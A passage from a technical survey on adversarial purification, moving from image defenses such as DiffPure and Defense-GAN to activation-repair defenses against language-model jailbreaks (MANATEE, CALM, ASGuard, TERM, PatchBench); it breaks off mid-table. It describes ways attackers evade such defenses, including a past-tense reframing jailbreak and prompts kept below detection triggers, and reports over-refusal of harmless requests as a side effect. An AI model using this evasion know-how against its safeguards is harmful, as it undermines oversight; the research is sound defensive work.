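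A radius of 0.64 is also small compared with the attacks used in standard tests. On CIFAR-10 it covers every attack that changes each color value by up to just under three steps, while the standard budget allows eight. A 256 × 256 ImageNet picture has 196,608 color values, so the same radius allows only about a third of a step per value if every value changes. Increasing $\sigma$ enlarges the radius for a given $p$, but it also hides more of the picture and so lowers $p$. Kassis and colleagues note that changes people cannot see may still exceed the certified radius, as smooth changes across a whole image easily can. Even inside the radius, the certificate guarantees only that the label will not change, so a picture of a cat that the smoothed classifier labels "truck" will keep that wrong label.

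## What purification does to an image

Randomized smoothing guarantees a label regardless of what the denoised image looks like, but the usual argument for purification depends on the image itself. It assumes that attacked images lie outside the region of natural images and that the purifier returns them to it with their meaning intact. Researchers have tested both assumptions by measuring purified images directly.

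### Nearness, naturalness and the right label

In the simplest picture, the natural region is a thin surface $M$ in the space of all pixel arrays. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, but an estimate cited in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* suggests that images of this size and kind vary in only about 30 independent ways. Projection replaces an attacked image $x'$ with the nearest point on the surface:

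$$P(x') = \arg\min_{m \in M} \|m - x'\|$$

If the clean image $x$ lies on $M$, it is one of the candidates, so $P(x')$ is at least as close to $x'$ as $x$ is. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\|P(x') - x\| \le \|P(x') - x'\| + \|x' - x\| \le 2\|x' - x\|$$

A perfect projector recovers the clean image almost exactly in the best case, when the attack points straight off the surface, but at worst it doubles the distance to the clean image.

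Descriptions of purifiers as projectors often conflate three claims: that the output is near the original, that it looks natural, and that the classifier labels it correctly. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) defines the first two separately. Distortion is the average difference between original and output, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x, \hat x)]$, for some distance $\Delta$. Realism is $-d(p_{\hat X}, p_X)$, where $d$ measures how much the distribution of outputs differs from that of natural images.

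A purifier can achieve one of these properties without the others. If it ignored its input and returned a random photograph, the result would be perfectly realistic, but the classifier's label for it would be useless. If it returned its input unchanged, the distortion would be no larger than the attack's, but the classifier would still be fooled. Low distortion and realism can even conflict. Räber and colleagues cite a proof that a method at the limit of what is possible can reduce distortion only by giving up realism.

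### Purified images lie farther from the originals

Nie and colleagues described DiffPure as recovering clean images from attacked ones. Liu Yuezhang and Wei checked this on CIFAR-10 by measuring each attacked image's distance from the clean original before and after purification. The attacks changed each color value by up to 8/255. Besides the standard purifier, they tested one that denoises deterministically and one that denoises without adding noise first.

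| Purifier | Euclidean distance | Largest change to a color value | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.08 → 3.64 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Deterministic denoising | 1.08 → 2.81 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |
| No initial noise | 1.15 → 3.08 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |

All three purifiers moved the images farther from the originals, more than doubling the Euclidean distance in every row. On ImageNet at 4/255, the distance rose from about 3.5 to 17.7. If clean images count as natural, a perfect projector, which returns the nearest natural image, could at most double the distance, so these purifiers do not find the nearest natural image.

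Pixel distances can exaggerate a difference, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes many values without changing how it looks. But structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images, fell.

With the standard purifier, the initial noise raised the distance from the original image to about 9.0, and denoising reduced it to 3.6, which is still larger than the distance the attack caused. Liu Yuezhang and Wei got almost the same result, an increase from 1.00 to 3.60, when they replaced the attack with random noise of the same maximum size. The purifier therefore redraws the details of any image, attacked or not. It brought images much closer to the originals only when the disturbance was far larger than a normal attack. In one such case, the distance fell from 16.1 to 9.3.

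Purified images might still be safe if they resembled natural images as a group, even if they didn't match their originals one by one. DiffPure's first theorem, about distributions moving closer together, supports this version of the second premise. Liu Yuezhang and Wei tested it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that an image network extracts from two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. Purification lowered the FID between attacked and clean images, but the purifiers with the lowest FID were not the most robust.

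### Compression

Liu Yuezhang and Wei propose compression as a different explanation. They made many copies of an image, added a small random change of length 1.00 to each, and purified them. The outputs were an average distance of 3.28 from their center when each purification drew its own random numbers, but only 0.24 when all the purifications used the same draw. For a given draw, the purifier moves a neighborhood of images to a new place and shrinks it. The new neighborhood is centered on the purified clean image, which can be far from the clean image itself.

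They measure the shrinking with the compression rate. For a small change $\eta$ and a fixed draw $\xi$, it is

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x + \eta) - f_\xi(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

averaged over random changes. A lower value means stronger compression. At a rate of 0.231, a change of 8/255 reaches the classifier as a change of about 1.8/255. The table lists some of their CIFAR-10 results in order of compression. The accuracies are for an attacker who knows the draw.

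| Purifier | Denoising steps | Compression rate | FID | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 | 0.420 | 0.198 | 1.0% |
| Deterministic denoising | 100 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 10.9% |
| No initial noise | 50 | 0.248 | 0.161 | 18.5% |
| Deterministic denoising | 150 | 0.241 | 0.148 | 15.6% |
| Standard | 100 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 23.7% |
| Standard | 150 | 0.201 | 0.139 | 35.3% |
| No initial noise | 100 | 0.195 | 0.184 | 34.9% |
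| No initial noise | 150 | 0.177 | 0.201 | 43.0% |

Accuracy rises almost steadily as compression gets stronger, but it doesn't track FID in the same way. The first and last rows have nearly the same FID, yet their accuracy differs by 42 points. Without initial noise, increasing the number of steps from 50 to 150 made the outputs look less natural but more than doubled the accuracy. FID is only a rough measure of naturalness, and these figures come from at most 1,000 images, so a better measure might still predict robustness.

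Accuracy is linked to compression because the classifier faces only the shrunken attack. For each image, Liu Yuezhang and Wei searched for the smallest attack that fools the classifier without a purifier. If purification shrinks attacks to 23% of their size, accuracy should equal the share of images that the classifier alone still labels correctly under attacks of 23% of the budget. With 100 steps, this rule predicted accuracies of 26.0% for the standard purifier (23.7% measured), 10.6% for deterministic denoising (10.9% measured) and 40.9% without initial noise (34.9% measured).

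The largest error is an overestimate, and there is a likely reason for it. The compression rate is an average over random directions, while an attacker can look for a direction that the purifier compresses less. The rule may also be too optimistic for larger images. It predicted 42.2% for a standard sampler on ImageNet, but an attack with BPDA and a known draw had already reduced accuracy to 29.5%. (Clean accuracy differed between the two tests, 73.6% against 68.5%, so the setups may not match exactly.)

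Compression is useful only if the purified images still belong to the correct classes. A purifier that turned every image into the same truck would compress perfectly, but the classifier could no longer tell the images apart. With the standard purifier at 100 steps, the classifier kept 85.8% accuracy on clean images, so most of the redrawn details did not matter to it.

### An example with two directions

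A small calculation shows which changes a purifier shrinks. Suppose an image consists of two independent numbers, both normally distributed around zero. Across natural images, the first has variance 100 and the second has variance 0.01. The purifier adds noise of variance 1 to each number, then returns the expected clean value given the noisy one.

If a clean number has variance $v$, the noisy number $y$ has variance $v + 1$, and its score is $-y/(v+1)$. Tweedie's formula gives the expected clean value as the noisy value plus the noise variance times the score:

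$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y - \frac{y}{v+1} = \frac{v}{v+1}\,y$$

With the noise fixed, an attack that shifts the input by $\delta$ shifts the output by $\frac{v}{v+1}\delta$.

| Direction | Natural variance | Share of a shift that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100/101 ≈ 99% |
| Unusual | 0.01 | 0.01/1.01 ≈ 1% |

The purifier removes shifts that are rare in natural images and leaves the ones that look like ordinary variation. It has no information about which shifts an attacker added.

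The same calculation explains why purified images end up farther from the clean image. The formula also applies to the noise the purifier adds, and 99% of that noise remains along the ordinary direction, so the output typically lands about 1 unit from the clean image even without an attack. If an attacker shifts the image by 0.5 along the unusual direction, purification reduces that shift to 0.005, but the distance to the clean image roughly doubles, from 0.5 to 1.

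Deterministic denoising is weaker in this model. It turns the noisy distribution into the clean one by rescaling, so the share that remains is $\sqrt{v/(v+1)}$. Along the unusual direction, 10% remains instead of 1%. This agrees with the weaker compression in the table above and suggests that reduced compression, not only reduced randomness, made the deterministic version of DiffPure easier to attack.

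Real images do not follow a normal distribution, and Liu Yuezhang and Wei found systematic departures from the Gaussian prediction, but its general pattern held. When they tracked a random change through a diffusion model, it shrank quickly at first and then more slowly, as the part that remained came to lie along the directions in which natural images vary. There are so few of these directions that almost all of a random change falls outside them, but an attacker can choose a change that lies along them.

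### Adversarial images inside the natural region

Such a choice breaks the first premise, because the attacked image no longer lies outside the natural region. Athalye and colleagues built examples for Defense-GAN, whose natural region is exactly the set of images that its generator $G$ can produce. Their attack searches over the generator's input vector instead of over pixels:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

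The first term keeps the image close to the original digit, and the second rewards misclassification. The search considers only generated images, which a perfect projector would return unchanged, so the attacker can leave the projector out of the gradient calculation. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterization and recommend it for defenses with vanishing or exploding gradients.

Against a hypothetical Defense-GAN with perfect projection, the attack succeeded on every image. It had to make larger changes to stay inside the natural region. Fooling the classifier without a purifier took an average change of Euclidean length 1.45, and the generated images had to differ from the originals by about 1.46 times that much. Ordinary attacks usually leave the natural region because the smallest changes that cause errors lie outside it, but errors can also be found inside it.

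The same images failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its gradient search often fails to find the vector that produced the image, even when that vector would match it exactly. It ends at a different generated digit that lacks the chosen error. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA to attack the actual search. This attack succeeded on only 45% of the images, although it could make larger changes than the first attack needed.

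Those failed attacks are poor evidence that Defense-GAN is robust. The defense resisted them because its projection was inaccurate. A more accurate search would bring it closer to its design goal but would also expose it to the attack that always works. BPDA is also a doubtful test of this defense, because a small change to the input can make the search jump to another digit.

Diffusion purifiers have no exact surface for an attacker to search, but the low-frequency attack that defeated majority votes fits the same pattern. Natural images vary widely in their smooth, large-scale patterns of light and color, so a purifier probably leaves smooth changes mostly intact.

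### Does an attack steer the purifier?

Kassis and colleagues go further and argue that an attack with correct gradients turns the purifier itself against the classifier. They begin with the standard theoretical case for purification. For a perfect score function, and leaving aside the noise added at the start, the chance that input $x$ produces output $\hat x$ is

$$\Pr(\hat x \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\hat x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\|\hat x - x\|_2^2}{2\,(1 - \alpha(t^*))}\right)$$

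where $p$ is the density of natural images. The first factor makes unnatural outputs very unlikely, and the second favors outputs near the input. Neither depends on the classifier, so a natural image that the classifier gets wrong is as likely as an equally natural one, at the same distance, that it gets right.

Kassis and colleagues object that a real score function is a trained network with weaknesses of its own. Their theorem concerns the attacker's goal, the average probability of a wrong label. Leaving out the intermediate images, this is

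$$Q(x) = \int \Pr(\neg y \mid \hat x)\; p_\theta(\hat x \mid x)\; d\hat x$$

where $p_\theta(\hat x \mid x)$ is the distribution of the purifier's outputs and $\neg y$ means any label except the true one. The classifier's verdict on a particular output does not depend on the input that led to it. The gradient therefore acts only on the purifier's term:

$$\nabla_x Q(x) = \int \Pr(\neg y \mid \hat x)\; \nabla_x\, p_\theta(\hat x \mid x)\; d\hat x$$

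The proof then shows that an attack with EOT estimates this quantity. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack targets the score network rather than the classifier and makes the score network generate images from an adversarial distribution.

The mathematics is sound, but it supports a weaker claim. The theorem describes the attacker as modifying the network's parameters, written $\theta_x^t$ to show that they depend on the input, but the weights never change. In the proof sketch, the attacker influences them only implicitly, by altering $x$. This changes the distribution of outputs, as it would for any preprocessing step that responds to its input, including plain random resizing.

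The split between purifier and classifier also depends on how one writes the gradient. As an average over draws, the gradient is $\mathbb{E}_\xi[\nabla_x \Pr(\neg y \mid f_\xi(x))]$, which contains the classifier's own gradient by the chain rule. The two expressions are equal, so neither can show that the attack targets one component instead of the other.

Most importantly, the theorem does not show how far an attacker can steer. In the two-direction example, the attacker controls 99% of a shift along one direction and 1% along the other, and the theorem holds equally for both. It would even hold for a purifier that always returned the same picture, although such a purifier has zero gradient and no attack on it can work. The evidence that diffusion purifiers are weak comes from the attacks Kassis and colleagues ran, and it does not depend on the theorem.

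The theorem corrects the idea that a purifier is a fixed filter that either blocks an attack or lets it through. It does not establish whether the steered outputs are unnatural images caused by errors in the score network or natural-looking images that the classifier gets wrong. Defense-GAN shows that an attack can succeed using only natural-looking images that the classifier gets wrong.

### Realistic reconstructions

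Räber and colleagues present evidence that steering is harder when the output has to look real. They studied image compressors, programs such as JPEG that store a picture in fewer bits and then rebuild it. Some recent compressors discard fine detail and generate a plausible replacement, such as leaf-like texture for a tree. A compressor used as a purifier might discard the attack along with the detail.

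These compressors suit a test of the second premise. The ones in the study make no random choices that an attacker would have to guess. They are also fast. One called CRDR processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier needs more than an hour. CRDR's realism setting lets the same network produce plainer or more lifelike pictures. The table shows accuracy with CRDR on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, attacked using projected gradient descent with exact gradients and perturbations of up to 4/255.

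| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

High realism gave better accuracy at every attack strength. Räber and colleagues also checked for obfuscated gradients and found a clear case in another compressor, Hyperprior. It kept about 79% accuracy under a 400-step attack, but it did equally well when they replaced its gradients with random numbers, so the gradients were useless. An attack that took gradients from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior cut its accuracy to 0.98%. The same method was weaker against high-realism CRDR, where it left 47.62% accuracy after ten steps, compared with 35.88% for exact gradients. The best tailored attack, which used gradients from a different realism setting, cut accuracy to 34.50%.

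Most of those tailored attacks ran for ten steps, which the table shows is too few to test the defense well, so the 400-step result of 19.22% is the better estimate. The paper also compares CRDR (35.88%) with Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier (42.15%), but it lists both as ten-step results, so the comparison does not show which would do better under a longer attack.

It is less clear whether realism itself stops the attack. Raising realism improved accuracy by 15.9 points without an attack and by 11.5 points under the strongest attack. Much of the gain may come from the classifier recognizing pictures more reliably when they have no compression artifacts. Realism does seem to add some protection, since 31% of the clean accuracy survived the attack with high realism and only 17% with low realism. But this difference could also come from the lack of artifacts, because an image that the classifier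 recognizes more confidently is harder to push across a decision boundary.

Realism may help mainly by avoiding artifacts that confuse an ordinary classifier, while compression determines how much of the attack gets through. If realism itself protected images, it should also help classifiers that are already robust, but when Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, accuracy fell for every one. The CIFAR-10 experiments also suggest that realism and robustness are separate, since skipping the initial noise made outputs less natural by FID but more robust. Measuring how much of an attack CRDR passes on at each realism setting would help separate the two effects.

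The attacks on CRDR also bear on the question the steering theorem left open. Räber and colleagues observed that successful changes followed the structure of the picture, especially the edges of objects. The attacks could change the invented details while the result still looked realistic to people. This suggests that an attacker can steer a reconstruction from one natural-looking image to another without pushing it out of the natural region.

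Räber and colleagues describe perfect realism as an ideal defense because it would project every input onto the distribution of natural images and so eliminate the attack. The attack on Defense-GAN is a counterexample, since the classifier was wrong every time even with perfect projection onto the generator's images. Diffusion-based compressors come closest to perfect realism, but they required too much compute to include in the study. In a small test of Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier against perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy was about 20%.

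## How language model activations are repaired

Image purifiers act on the pixels, before the classifier sees them, and usually process every image. A language model has dozens of layers and computes new hidden states for every token, so the designer of an activation repair has more to decide:

1. Where to act, meaning which layer and which tokens.
2. What triggers a repair.
3. Which target region the repaired state should lie in.
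4. How to move the state there.

Let $c(h)$ be a score for how suspicious a hidden state $h$ looks, $\tau$ a threshold, and $R(h)$ a version of $h$ inside the target region. A general repair is then

$$\tilde h = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } c(h) \le \tau \\ h + \lambda\,(R(h) - h) & \text{if } c(h) > \tau \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. In these terms, DiffPure acts on pixels, has no trigger, aims for the natural region, and moves images by adding noise and removing it.

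A trigger avoids needless changes to ordinary text, but it has to be very accurate. If it wrongly fires on 1% of ordinary tokens, independently of each other, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of at least one needless repair. A trigger also gives the attacker a second way to succeed, because a state that stays below the threshold is not repaired.

### From pixels to embeddings

Two earlier defenses applied purification to internal vectors while keeping the true labels that make image defenses easy to score.

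*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP turns each image or text into a vector, called its embedding, and classifies an image by finding the class description, such as "a photo of a cat", whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between vectors, so CLIPure rescales each embedding to length one. One version measures how natural an embedding is with a diffusion model taken from the image generator DALL-E 2. The other uses no generative model and instead measures the embedding's similarity to the text "a photo of a.", with the class left out.

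Their case for embeddings rests on a lower bound for what they call purification risk, a measure of how far purification is from reversing the attack:

$$\text{risk} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla \log p(x_{\text{adv}})\|^2\right]\sigma^2 \Delta t \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{adv}} \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise strength and $\Delta t$ a short time interval. The bound is lower where the density is smoother and where attacked inputs are easier to tell from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet images and found that a diffusion model of pixels could hardly separate them from clean images. The divergence between attacked and clean images was several orders of magnitude larger for CLIP embeddings than for pixels. This supports the first premise of purification better than the pixel experiments. But a lower bound cannot show that the risk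 is low, and these attacks targeted CLIP without a purifier. An attacker who knew about the purifier could look for images whose embeddings seem natural.

Under AutoAttack, CLIPure reached 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the previous best result was 71.7%, and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, up from 59.6%. The version without a generative model is hard to explain as a purifier. Suppose it takes small steps up the gradient of the cosine similarity. If $z$ is the image embedding and $b$ the embedding of the blank text, both of length one, every step produces a mixture of the two. The purified vector is then proportional to $z + \kappa b$ for some positive $\kappa$, and CLIP ranks each class $c$, with text embedding $t_c$, by

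$$z \cdot t_c + \kappa\, b \cdot t_c$$

The first term is the ranking without a purifier. The second term favors classes whose descriptions resemble the blank text, and the picture affects only its weight $\kappa$. Such a step cannot separate an attack from what the picture shows, so high robustness from this version would be surprising. An evaluator who finds it should first check whether the attack had usable gradients.

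*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) repairs the hidden states of text classifiers, in which an encoder turns the text into hidden states and a small final layer predicts a label from them. Li and colleagues trained the encoder adversarially, froze it, and placed after it a diffusion layer trained to remove noise added to clean hidden states. At run time, the system makes ten copies of the final hidden states, adds one step of noise to each, removes noise for five steps, and averages the results. This takes much less computation than running the whole encoder ten times, because only the diffusion layer processes all ten copies. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it can hardly mask an attack the way DiffPure's noise is meant to. Most of the effect must come from the denoising and averaging.

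On a news classification task, an adversarially trained classifier kept 54.7% accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces influential words with synonyms. The diffusion layer raised this to 84.5% and lowered clean accuracy only from 95.0% to 94.8%. The average number of queries per attack roughly doubled, from 426 to 877. TextFooler finds influential words by removing each one and checking how the prediction changes. Li and colleagues attribute their result partly to the repaired states making vulnerable words harder to find, much as the early defense of PixelDefend relied on a difficult search. They also report state-of-the-art results against two white-box attacks.

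### The Generative Latent Prior

A chat model generates open-ended text, so a repair has to leave the hidden states usable for many later tokens. Luo and colleagues trained diffusion models, which they call Generative Latent Priors, on a billion residual stream vectors. These models are the best documented tool for such repairs.

They ran two Llama language models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on web documents and collected the hidden states from a middle layer. They then standardized the vectors so that each coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1. Each training step mixes a standardized vector $z_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

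$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t = 0$ the vector is intact, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. A network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the velocity $u = \epsilon - z_0$, which points from the data toward the noise. This form of diffusion training is called flow matching. To remove noise, one follows the predicted velocity $\hat u$ backward, from time $t$ to an earlier time $t'$:

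$$z_{t'} = z_t + (t' - t)\,\hat u(z_t, t)$$

The method cleans up a hidden state after someone has added a steering vector to it:

1. Standardize the steered state.
2. Mix it half and half with noise, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$.
3. Follow the velocity back to $t = 0$, over 20 evenly spaced times.
4. Undo the standardization and pass the result to the next layer.

The starting time involves the same trade-off as $t^*$ in DiffPure.

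The earlier example with two directions roughly illustrates the effect of starting at 0.5. An even mixture adds noise with as much variance as an average coordinate. The reverse steps add no new noise, so the formula for deterministic denoising applies, and the share of a shift that remains is 10% for a direction with natural variance 0.01, 71% for variance 1 and over 99% for variance 100. The same shares of the added noise remain, so an ordinary hidden state comes back changed, as clean images do from DiffPure. An edit along a direction in which hidden states vary widely comes back almost whole. This is desirable for steering, where the concept should survive while the artifacts disappear, but an attack along such a direction would also survive.

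The repair helps steering most when the steering vector is at least as long as the average hidden state. In one example, steering the larger model toward the vocabulary of scientific testing made it repeat a phrase over and over, but with the repair it wrote an ordinary sentence on the subject. Luo and colleagues tested 500 steering directions, using a language model to judge the outputs. At the same level of fluency, repaired outputs expressed the intended concept more strongly than unrepaired ones.

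### Fidelity, cost and limits

Luo and colleagues used two indirect measures of realism because people can't tell whether a hidden state is realistic by looking at it. The first, the Fréchet distance, compares the means and covariances of generated and real hidden states. The second, the added loss, is the increase in the language model's prediction error when reconstructed states replace the real ones at a layer. The team compared its model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each hidden state as a combination of a few learned features.

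| Measure | Generative Latent Prior | Sparse autoencoder | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, 1-billion Llama | 0.53 | 1.99 | 0.22 |
| Fréchet distance, 8-billion Llama | 5.93 | 6.91 | 2.60 |
| Added loss, 8-billion Llama | 0.0513 | 0.1976 | 0 |
| Added loss, chat version | 0.0860 | 0.2224 | 0 |

The ideal Fréchet distance is above zero because two finite samples of real states differ from each other. On the larger model, the distance between generated and real states is more than twice this ideal. Luo and colleagues call the generated states nearly indistinguishable from real ones, but their plots of the two main directions of variation support that description better than the Fréchet distance does.

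The added loss is more useful for judging a defense, because it shows what happens when a repair without a trigger processes ordinary text. The test covered 2,048 passages of up to 128 tokens and replaced the state of every token except special markers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the diffusion model's added loss of 0.0513 raises perplexity by about 5%, compared with 22% for the autoencoder. On the chat version the rise is about 9%, because the diffusion model was trained on the base model's states. Jailbreaks target chat models, so a defender would probably want to train on their states instead. The comparison with the autoencoder is also uneven, because the diffusion model has 3.4 billion parameters and the autoencoder has 1 billion.

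Running the 3.4-billion-parameter diffusion model about 20 times for each token takes roughly eight times as much computation as the 8-billion-parameter language model needs to process the token. Smaller diffusion models would use less computation but be less accurate. Across the sizes Luo and colleagues trained, halving the gap between the training loss and its estimated floor took about 60 times as much computation.

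The model also processes each token separately, so it can detect an unusual vector but not an unusual sequence of individually ordinary vectors. This matters because a jailbreak can spread its effect over a long prompt. The model also works at only one layer. A trial version for all 16 layers of the smaller Llama had a somewhat higher Fréchet distance at the middle layer, 0.66 compared with 0.55 for a specialized model.

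Luo and colleagues did not test the repair against an attacker, and in one experiment it strengthened steering toward a harmful persona. They suggest that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual hidden states, which a defense could use to decide when to act.

### MANATEE

*MANATEE*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, uses this kind of model as a defense and is the closest counterpart to DiffPure inside a language model. It learns the score function of benign hidden states and uses diffusion to move anomalous states toward safe regions. Like DiffPure, it trains without examples of attacks, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

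The abstract reports tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. The defense preserved the models' usefulness on benign inputs and reduced the attack success rate "by up to 100%" on certain datasets, so in the best case no attack succeeded. The abstract gives neither an average nor the weakest result. It also omits the layer, the amount of noise, the rule for deciding that a state is anomalous, the names of the attacks, and any test against an attacker who knew about the defense. DiffPure's measured robustness depended heavily on the attack, so a best case without a named attack is weak evidence.

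The abstract criticizes defenses that use binary classifiers because they fail when an attack falls outside the boundary they have learned. But a method that repairs only anomalous states also has to draw a boundary between anomalous and ordinary states. Learning that boundary from benign data avoids dependence on known attacks, but an attacker can still look for prompts whose states stay on the ordinary side.

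### Repairs without a diffusion model

Several cheaper methods change hidden states without learning their full distribution. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, move each neuron's value from its distribution in unwanted text, such as insults, to its distribution in wanted text. They sort a few hundred values from each kind of text, pair them by rank, and fit a line $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ through the pairs. The repaired value is

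$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

An ordinary steering vector corresponds to $\omega = 1$, so it shifts every value by the same amount. Fitting $\omega$ also matches the spread of the target distribution. Limiting $\lambda$ to between 0 and 1 prevents the overshooting that large steering vectors can cause.

Apple's summary page of the same title reports that this made toxic text 7.5 times rarer for a small Gemma model and 4.3 times rarer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the two models lost 1.8 and 0.8 points. The test prompts were known to provoke toxic text, but nobody had optimized them against the method. When Rodríguez and colleagues suppress a behavior, they leave any value outside the range seen in the unwanted examples unchanged, because the fitted line may be wrong there. This would matter in a defense, since a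 purifier makes its largest changes to the most unusual inputs.

Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, remove harmful components instead. They collect the last layer's output for harmful and harmless answers and find the main directions in each group. To process a new state, CALM subtracts the mean $\mu$, applies a whitening matrix $W$ that makes all directions uncorrelated and equally variable, and rotates the result with a matrix $Q$ so that each concept lies along one axis. A matrix $P$ sets the harmful axes to zero, and the inverse steps restore the original coordinates:

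$$\tilde h = W^{-1} Q^{-1} P\, Q\, W (h - \mu) + \mu$$

The repair runs for every generated token, without a trigger. It changes the last layer's output, which no later layer uses, so it affects which token the model picks but not the model's other internal states.

The outputs were less harmful than the unmodified model's in 23 of 32 comparisons, including all 12 for Llama models but only 5 of 12 for Gemma models. Removing five or more concepts from Gemma models raised their perplexity on harmless answers from under 7 to over 150. The concepts can also be hard to separate. Belo and colleagues found one axis that represented identity theft at one end and bomb making at the other.

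*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) targets a single weakness. Some chat models refuse to explain how to make a firebomb but will answer if asked how people made one in the past. The researchers traced this failure to a small set of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. They learned factors that rescale the outputs of those heads, fine-tuned the model to refuse while the rescaling was in place, and then removed the rescaling. The final fix is therefore in the model's weights, and the activation repair is only a training aid.

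On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the repair cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 8% and left the MMLU score at 68.2%. But the repaired model refused 66.8% of a set of harmless requests chosen to be difficult, up from 28.9%. Some competing methods did worse, but these figures do not support the paper's description of the repair as surgical. Using the rescaling without fine-tuning cut a Gemma model's MMLU score from 72.2% to 50.3%.

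Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, do without a target region. Their trigger is the entropy of the model's attention at one layer. If a head spreads its attention over $K$ earlier positions with weights $p_i$, its normalized entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 when all attention goes to one position and 1 when it is evenly spread. TERM compares the entropy during the answer with its level while the model read the prompt. A rise that persists increases a control signal $C_t$ between 0 and 1. The repair then rescales what the layer adds to the residual stream for recent tokens:

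$$\tilde h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \omega_t\,(h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \omega_t = \max(1 - \beta C_t,\, -1)$$

where $\beta$ sets the sensitivity. A small signal leaves the layer's contribution almost unchanged, a larger one shrinks it, and a very large one reverses it.

Across seven kinds of jailbreak, the share of attacks that failed against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 38.1% to 97.0%. Refusals of harmless but sensitive requests fell from 5.6% to 1.4%, and the model kept 94.3% of its speed. Results for Qwen2.5 were similar, and those for Gemma-2 were somewhat lower. The gain was small on some other models, such as Qwen3-8B, where the share of failed attacks rose from 66.7% to 68.4%.

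It is unclear why the method works. When Dang and colleagues prevented $\omega_t$ from becoming negative, only 41.7% of the attacks failed, barely more than without a defense. So damping the layer is not enough, and its contribution has to be reversed. No theory predicts that the reversed state should be safe. The success rate alone does not show whether the model refused or wrote something useless. Dang and colleagues leave attacks designed around TERM to future work.

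### The methods side by side

| Method | Where it acts | Trigger | Target region | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuseDef, Li and colleagues | Final hidden states of a text classifier | None | Clean hidden states | Slight noise, denoising, averaging |
| Generative Latent Prior, Luo and colleagues | One middle layer, each token separately | None; applied after steering | Ordinary hidden states | Strong noise, then denoising |
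| *MANATEE* | Not stated | Anomalous states; rule not stated | Benign hidden states | Diffusion with a learned score |
| Activation Transport, Rodríguez and colleagues | Individual neurons in many layers | Value within the observed range | Values typical of wanted text | Linear map |
| CALM, Belo and colleagues | Last layer, every generated token | None | States without harmful components | Projection |
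| ASGuard, Park and colleagues | Selected attention heads, during training | None | None | Rescaling, then fine-tuning |
| TERM, Dang and colleagues | One layer, recent tokens | Rising attention entropy | None | Shrinking or reversing the layer's update |

The evidence from image purification applies most directly to the first three methods, which learn what clean vectors look like and move other vectors toward them. These methods depend on all three premises of the argument for purification. ASGuard and TERM do not depend on the premise that attacked states lie outside a natural region, so evidence against it does not weaken the case for them. Every method in the table depends on the third premise, that an attacker who knows how the repair works cannot get around it.

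### Measuring side effects

An image purifier's side effects can be measured by the drop in accuracy on clean images. For chat models, designers report several measures that partly replace this one, including perplexity, exam scores such as MMLU, and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. These are all averages over broad collections of text, so they can miss damage from a repair, which may fall mostly on requests similar to the ones it is meant to block.

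*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured that damage using 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a harmful answer, 50 for each model. For each case, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants of the prompt, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless neighbors, five with the same sentence structure and five that reused the alarming words. A good repair makes the model refuse the original prompt and its variants but answer the harmless neighbors. An automatic classifier identified refusals and agreed with human annotators on 92.6% of a sample.

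Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods that push hidden states toward refusal. AST does so for every prompt. CAST does so only when the hidden state matches a learned pattern, AdaSteer varies the strength with estimated harmfulness, and AlphaSteer learns constraints meant to spare harmless prompts. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbors answered | MMLU |
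|---|---|---|---|
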